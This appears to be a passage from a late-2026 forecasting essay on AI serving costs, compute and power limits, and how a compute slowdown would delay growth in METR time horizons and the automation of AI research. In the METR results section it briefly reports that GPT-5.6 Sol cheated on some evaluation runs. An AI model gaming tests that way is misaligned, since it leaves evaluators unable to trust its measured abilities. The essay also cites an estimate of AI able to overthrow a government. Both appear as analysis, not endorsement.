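The data shortage explains most of the projected rise in costs. With unlimited text, the best model for the 2031 training budget would have 12 trillion active parameters instead of 48 trillion. By the same method, it would cost about $3 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens to serve. At a 70% margin, its input price would be $7 to $8, below the $10 that Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.

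The evidence for dividing the shortfall evenly between model size and repetition is weak, and only the developers know how much data they have. Images, video and code from users could add a lot to the 200 trillion tokens, although a model may learn less from a token of code than from a token of ordinary text. Developers could also train smaller models for longer or have them learn from larger ones, as they already do for their cheaper products.

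Another objection is that, in some newer experiments, the best balance between parameters and text appears to shift towards more text as training runs grow. Leading models would then have fewer active parameters if enough text were available, but the data shortage would be worse. Those experiments used at most 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 70 million times fewer than the 2031 training run, so they are weak evidence about models of that size.

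### Affordable to sell, but not cheaper

A developer can afford to sell a model if customers will pay enough to cover the cost of serving it and help fund the next one. Customers may still pay more than they do today. With the assumed mix of tokens, the 2031 model would cost 7 to 9 times as much to serve as Mythos 5. Its price would be only three times as high because the developer would accept a margin of 70% instead of 88 to 89%. Reading 500,000 fresh tokens would cost a customer $15, compared with $5 today.

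Customers satisfied with Mythos 5 would benefit more from the new hardware. Running the same model on second-year Feynman chips would cost about $0.33 per million input tokens and $3.50 per million output tokens, respectively 2.4 and 3.6 times less than today. Better methods would reduce the cost further by letting a smaller model do the same work.

The larger model would have to do work worth the higher price. As a rough guess based on training compute, the 2028 model might improve on Mythos 5 as much as Mythos 5 improved on GPT-5.1, a leading model of late 2025. The improvement from 2028 to 2031 would probably be smaller, because the data shortage gets worse and sparsity stops increasing.

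The larger model would also use far more capacity per output token. With 12.5 fresh input tokens for every output token, as in the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, a gigawatt of GB300s could generate about 18 million output tokens per second with Mythos 5, while a gigawatt of Feynman chips could generate only about 2.2 million with the 2031 model.

Renting 40 GW of chips at the assumed rate would cost one developer about $620 billion a year. With cooling and other equipment in the same proportion as at Abilene, the data centres housing those chips would need about 58 GW at full power. The IEA projects that average demand from all the world's data centres will rise by roughly that much between 2025 and 2030. A single developer is therefore unlikely to have 40 GW of chips by the end of 2030 unless construction goes much faster than the IEA expects.

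A power shortage alone would not make the tokens unaffordable, because a developer with less training compute would build a smaller model. Under the projection's rules, a model trained with half the compute would have about 40% fewer active parameters, which would reduce the cost of input by the same proportion. Slower construction therefore threatens the size of the 2031 model more than the price of its tokens.

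## How far slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities

If data centres take longer to build, developers will have less computing power for research, and their models will improve more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that progress slows in proportion, so if research compute grows at half its former rate, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete also grows at half its former rate.

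They measure ability by time horizon, a metric from METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it succeeds half the time. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so the horizon isn't how long an agent can work alone. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019.

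### From research compute to time horizon

The calculation starts from effective compute, which is the number of operations in a training run (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods (A):

time horizon = F(A × C)

F stands for whatever relationship connects the two. If new methods double A, a developer gets the same result from half the operations.

Better methods come from experiments, which also use computing power (E):

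yearly increase in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth of A depends on E^λ ÷ A^β. That growth can stay steady only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so in the long run:

growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experimental compute grow at the same rate. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ ÷ β) times that rate, and:

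growth rate of time horizon = s × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth rate of research compute

Here, *s* is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Time horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that *s* stayed constant.

Whitfill and colleagues put s at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. With those values, increasing training compute tenfold makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if methods stay the same. Increasing both training and experimental compute tenfold makes it 7.7 times as long, once the experiments have produced better methods.

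Halving the exponential growth rate of compute would turn fourfold growth a year into twofold growth. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Methods take time to respond to a change in compute, but at recent growth rates half of the adjustment happens within months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the argument is right, a plot of time horizon against training compute, with both scales logarithmic, should be a straight line for models that share the same methods, and its slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues could check this prediction.

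They used two open model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave 30 data points across about four orders of magnitude of compute. Straight lines with a shared slope fitted these points with an R² of 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

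The lines flatten at the top, where the largest models have shorter horizons than the slope predicts. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of text to model size, which affects how efficiently a model uses its training compute, differed between sizes. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the least that could have produced the same training loss (the error in predicting text). The R² rose to 0.949, but some of the flattening remained.

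A slowdown in compute growth would cause a longer delay if the curve flattens, because each further gain would need a larger increase in compute. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a flattening curve, the R² rose to 0.972 and the projected delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

The test can't show which curve is right for current models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the guess for Claude Mythos 5. Neither family consists of reasoning models, which also improve by using more compute when answering. Whitfill and colleagues call the results broadly consistent with their theory but not decisive.

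### What a slowdown would cost in years

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate after 2030, and that computing per dollar would improve as it had since 2018. On this path, OpenAI's compute stays close to its earlier trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

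If compute growth slows, AI agents would reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

Slower growth delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later would take two years instead of one, and a milestone due four years later would take eight instead of four. Delaying the slowdown by a year would bring both forward by a year.

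The same rule can convert the growth rates discussed earlier into delays. The table assumes that research compute grows as fast as overall compute and that, at the current rate of compute growth, the time horizon doubles every seven months. The last column shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from 12 hours to one working month (167 hours).

| Case | Growth in computing per year | Time horizon doubles every | From 12 hours to one month |
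|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth continues | 3.4× | 7 months | 2.2 years |
| IEA electricity projection, with better chips | 1.8× | 15 months | 4.6 years |
| Slower growth in chip output, from a reply to Nesov | 1.56× | 19 months | 6.1 years |
| Flat spending, in Nesov's argument | 1.4× | 25 months | 8.1 years |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted a milder effect, in which limits on compute would slow growth in the time horizon "somewhat" and developers would make up part of the loss by investing more in methods. Whitfill and colleagues' main model excludes this possibility because it assumes that better methods come only from more experimental compute.

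### What METR has measured since

Time horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | No reliable figure | 11 to more than 270 hours |

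The ranges for the two Claude models are 95% confidence intervals. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depends on how METR scores runs in which the model cheated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

From o1 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon doubled roughly every 3.3 months. If it always grew in proportion to compute, research compute would have needed to grow about 13-fold a year, far above the 3.4-fold growth in the world's AI computing speed. OpenAI and Anthropic may have expanded faster than the world as a whole, but probably not by that much. More likely, developers greatly increased reinforcement learning, which could bring a large one-time gain without changing the long-run trend.

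The speed of improvement is easier to measure than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10%, while individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. METR is running out of hard tasks, since only 5 of its 228 take people 16 hours or longer. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

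The 2033 forecast for one-month tasks may already be out of date. In early 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence that horizons on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. A one-month horizon would then be less than one doubling away, and agents could reach it before the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues expect.

It is less clear what a one-month horizon would mean. METR points out that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take a person months involve other people. Cotra argues that such projects can often be divided into tasks of a few weeks, which separate agents could do. If so, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of almost any length, and time horizons would start to grow faster than exponentially.

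Data from actual work suggest much shorter horizons, especially at high reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts the best models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale. This is 133 times the 80% horizon for agents' work inside OpenAI, implying that the latter is only about 12 minutes.

Agents do better when the required reliability is lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its November report on how its researchers use agents, found that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the gap between 46% and 80% may come from tasks that nobody could complete as written. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

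If 12 minutes is the right starting point, one-month tasks at 80% reliability are nearly ten doublings away. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach them in 2032 even without a slowdown, so a slowdown in 2028 would affect most of that progress.

How severe the slowdown would be depends on what OpenAI builds. Since the 2025 projection, OpenAI has leased the 10 GW campus described earlier, which could postpone the slowdown if most of the campus is running by 2028 or 2029.

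### Chips for customers and chips for research

Whitfill and colleagues count only the compute that OpenAI uses for training and experiments. They leave out the compute used to serve customers, although customers and researchers compete for the same chips.

In the model, a one-time shift of chips from research to serving customers causes only a short delay. If a developer permanently moves a third of its research chips while its total keeps growing 3.4-fold a year, research compute returns to its earlier level in about four months, so later milestones arrive about four months late. A continuing decline in research's share of the chips has a larger effect. If that share fell from 60% to 20% over five years, research compute would grow 2.7-fold a year instead of 3.4-fold, and the time horizon would grow about 18% more slowly.

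Profits from serving customers also fund research. At a gross margin of 70%, the gross profit from each chip that serves customers is enough to rent 2.3 more chips, compared with two thirds of a chip at 40%. The developer also has to pay its staff out of that profit. Long contexts could therefore slow research by reducing margins, even if customers kept buying them.

Revenue helps only if there are chips to rent. During the shortage in the spring of 2026, a developer that wanted more research compute quickly had to serve fewer customers or outbid other companies. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August that leading developers were moving chips from serving customers to training models. They could also outbid other companies because they earned more from each chip. Patel estimated that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI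 and Anthropic.

Researchers now use a lot of inference. In OpenAI's November report, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports use of up to $23,000 a day.

The cost to OpenAI is lower than the list price. If OpenAI's margin is between 70% and 88%, and a chip rents for $3.30 an hour, $2,400 of usage at list price would occupy four to nine chips for a day. A thousand researchers at that level would need 4,000 to 9,000 chips, or 1 to 2% of the 400,000 at Abilene. But usage was recently doubling about every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Six more months of that growth would multiply usage by 64 and occupy most or all of Abilene's chips, so growth can't stay that fast for long.

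The model doesn't count this use of chips at all, although it may now contribute to research as much as some experiments do.

### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments, not researchers, limit the pace of new methods. Critics are more likely to reject this assumption than any other in the model. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own methods ever faster without more chips.

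An appendix to the paper adds human researchers to the model. It uses weights based on an estimate for OpenAI, with labour contributing about two thirds to the production of new methods and experimental compute one third. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because OpenAI's staff grows only 1.6-fold a year and because compute still matters directly in training.

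AI agents could make the research workforce grow much faster. By the same equation, the workforce would have to grow 6.7-fold a year to offset a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. Additional people, additional agents and better agents would all count towards that growth.

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up research comes from METR staff who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on benchmarks, training compute and staffing. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

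Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

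This is hard to reconcile with a model in which progress can speed up only if compute growth does. It doesn't refute the model, because faster growth in experimental compute could also speed up progress. The estimate is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falling to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

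A small experiment also found that better models save researchers time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match the other group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

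If every kind of research sped up that much, growing the workforce 6.7-fold would still take two or three such improvements a year on top of normal hiring, which is a demanding pace. Other kinds of research may also speed up less than optimising a script, which suits AI unusually well because the result is easy to measure.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that much of AI research is like mathematics, where AI recently solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 88 hours. Developers mainly want to know whether a new training recipe works, and they can usually test that without a deep theory of why. Patel adds that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier, since the main ideas already existed. If so, the missing step was combining those ideas, which AI systems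 could do without tiring.

The transformer also shows the limits of this argument. Its advantage grew with scale, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found, but it was already large enough in small models to be detected in experiments that used little compute. AI researchers with few chips would find methods like the transformer but miss any that help only in large models.

OpenAI's data show that its agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in its measures of code and experiments.

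AI agents that do research also need chips. An agent that spends a day choosing better experiments uses computing power that could have run some of them. If a developer's total compute grows more slowly, so does the number of agents it can run, unless each agent needs less compute. Whitfill and colleagues note that their original result holds if growth in labour and compute slows together. Since the cost of a given level of ability has been falling quickly, labour growth would probably slow less than compute growth, which would make the delays shorter than their main forecast.

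### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters disagree most about whether AI will automate its own research before compute growth slows. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought this was probably most of a decade away.

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam within a year, but has a median date of 2040 for full automation.

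Other short forecasts assume that developers keep going at full speed. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an alignment researcher, sees a one-in-three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year if nothing slows development. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Small changes in assumptions can move such dates by decades. METR notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one parameter can shift the arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050. That parameter sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, and there is little data to estimate it from.

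If Patel or Kokotajlo is right, a slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay the automation of AI research by much. The delay would be much longer if Erdil's median forecast is right, because most of the years before 2040 would come after the slowdown began.
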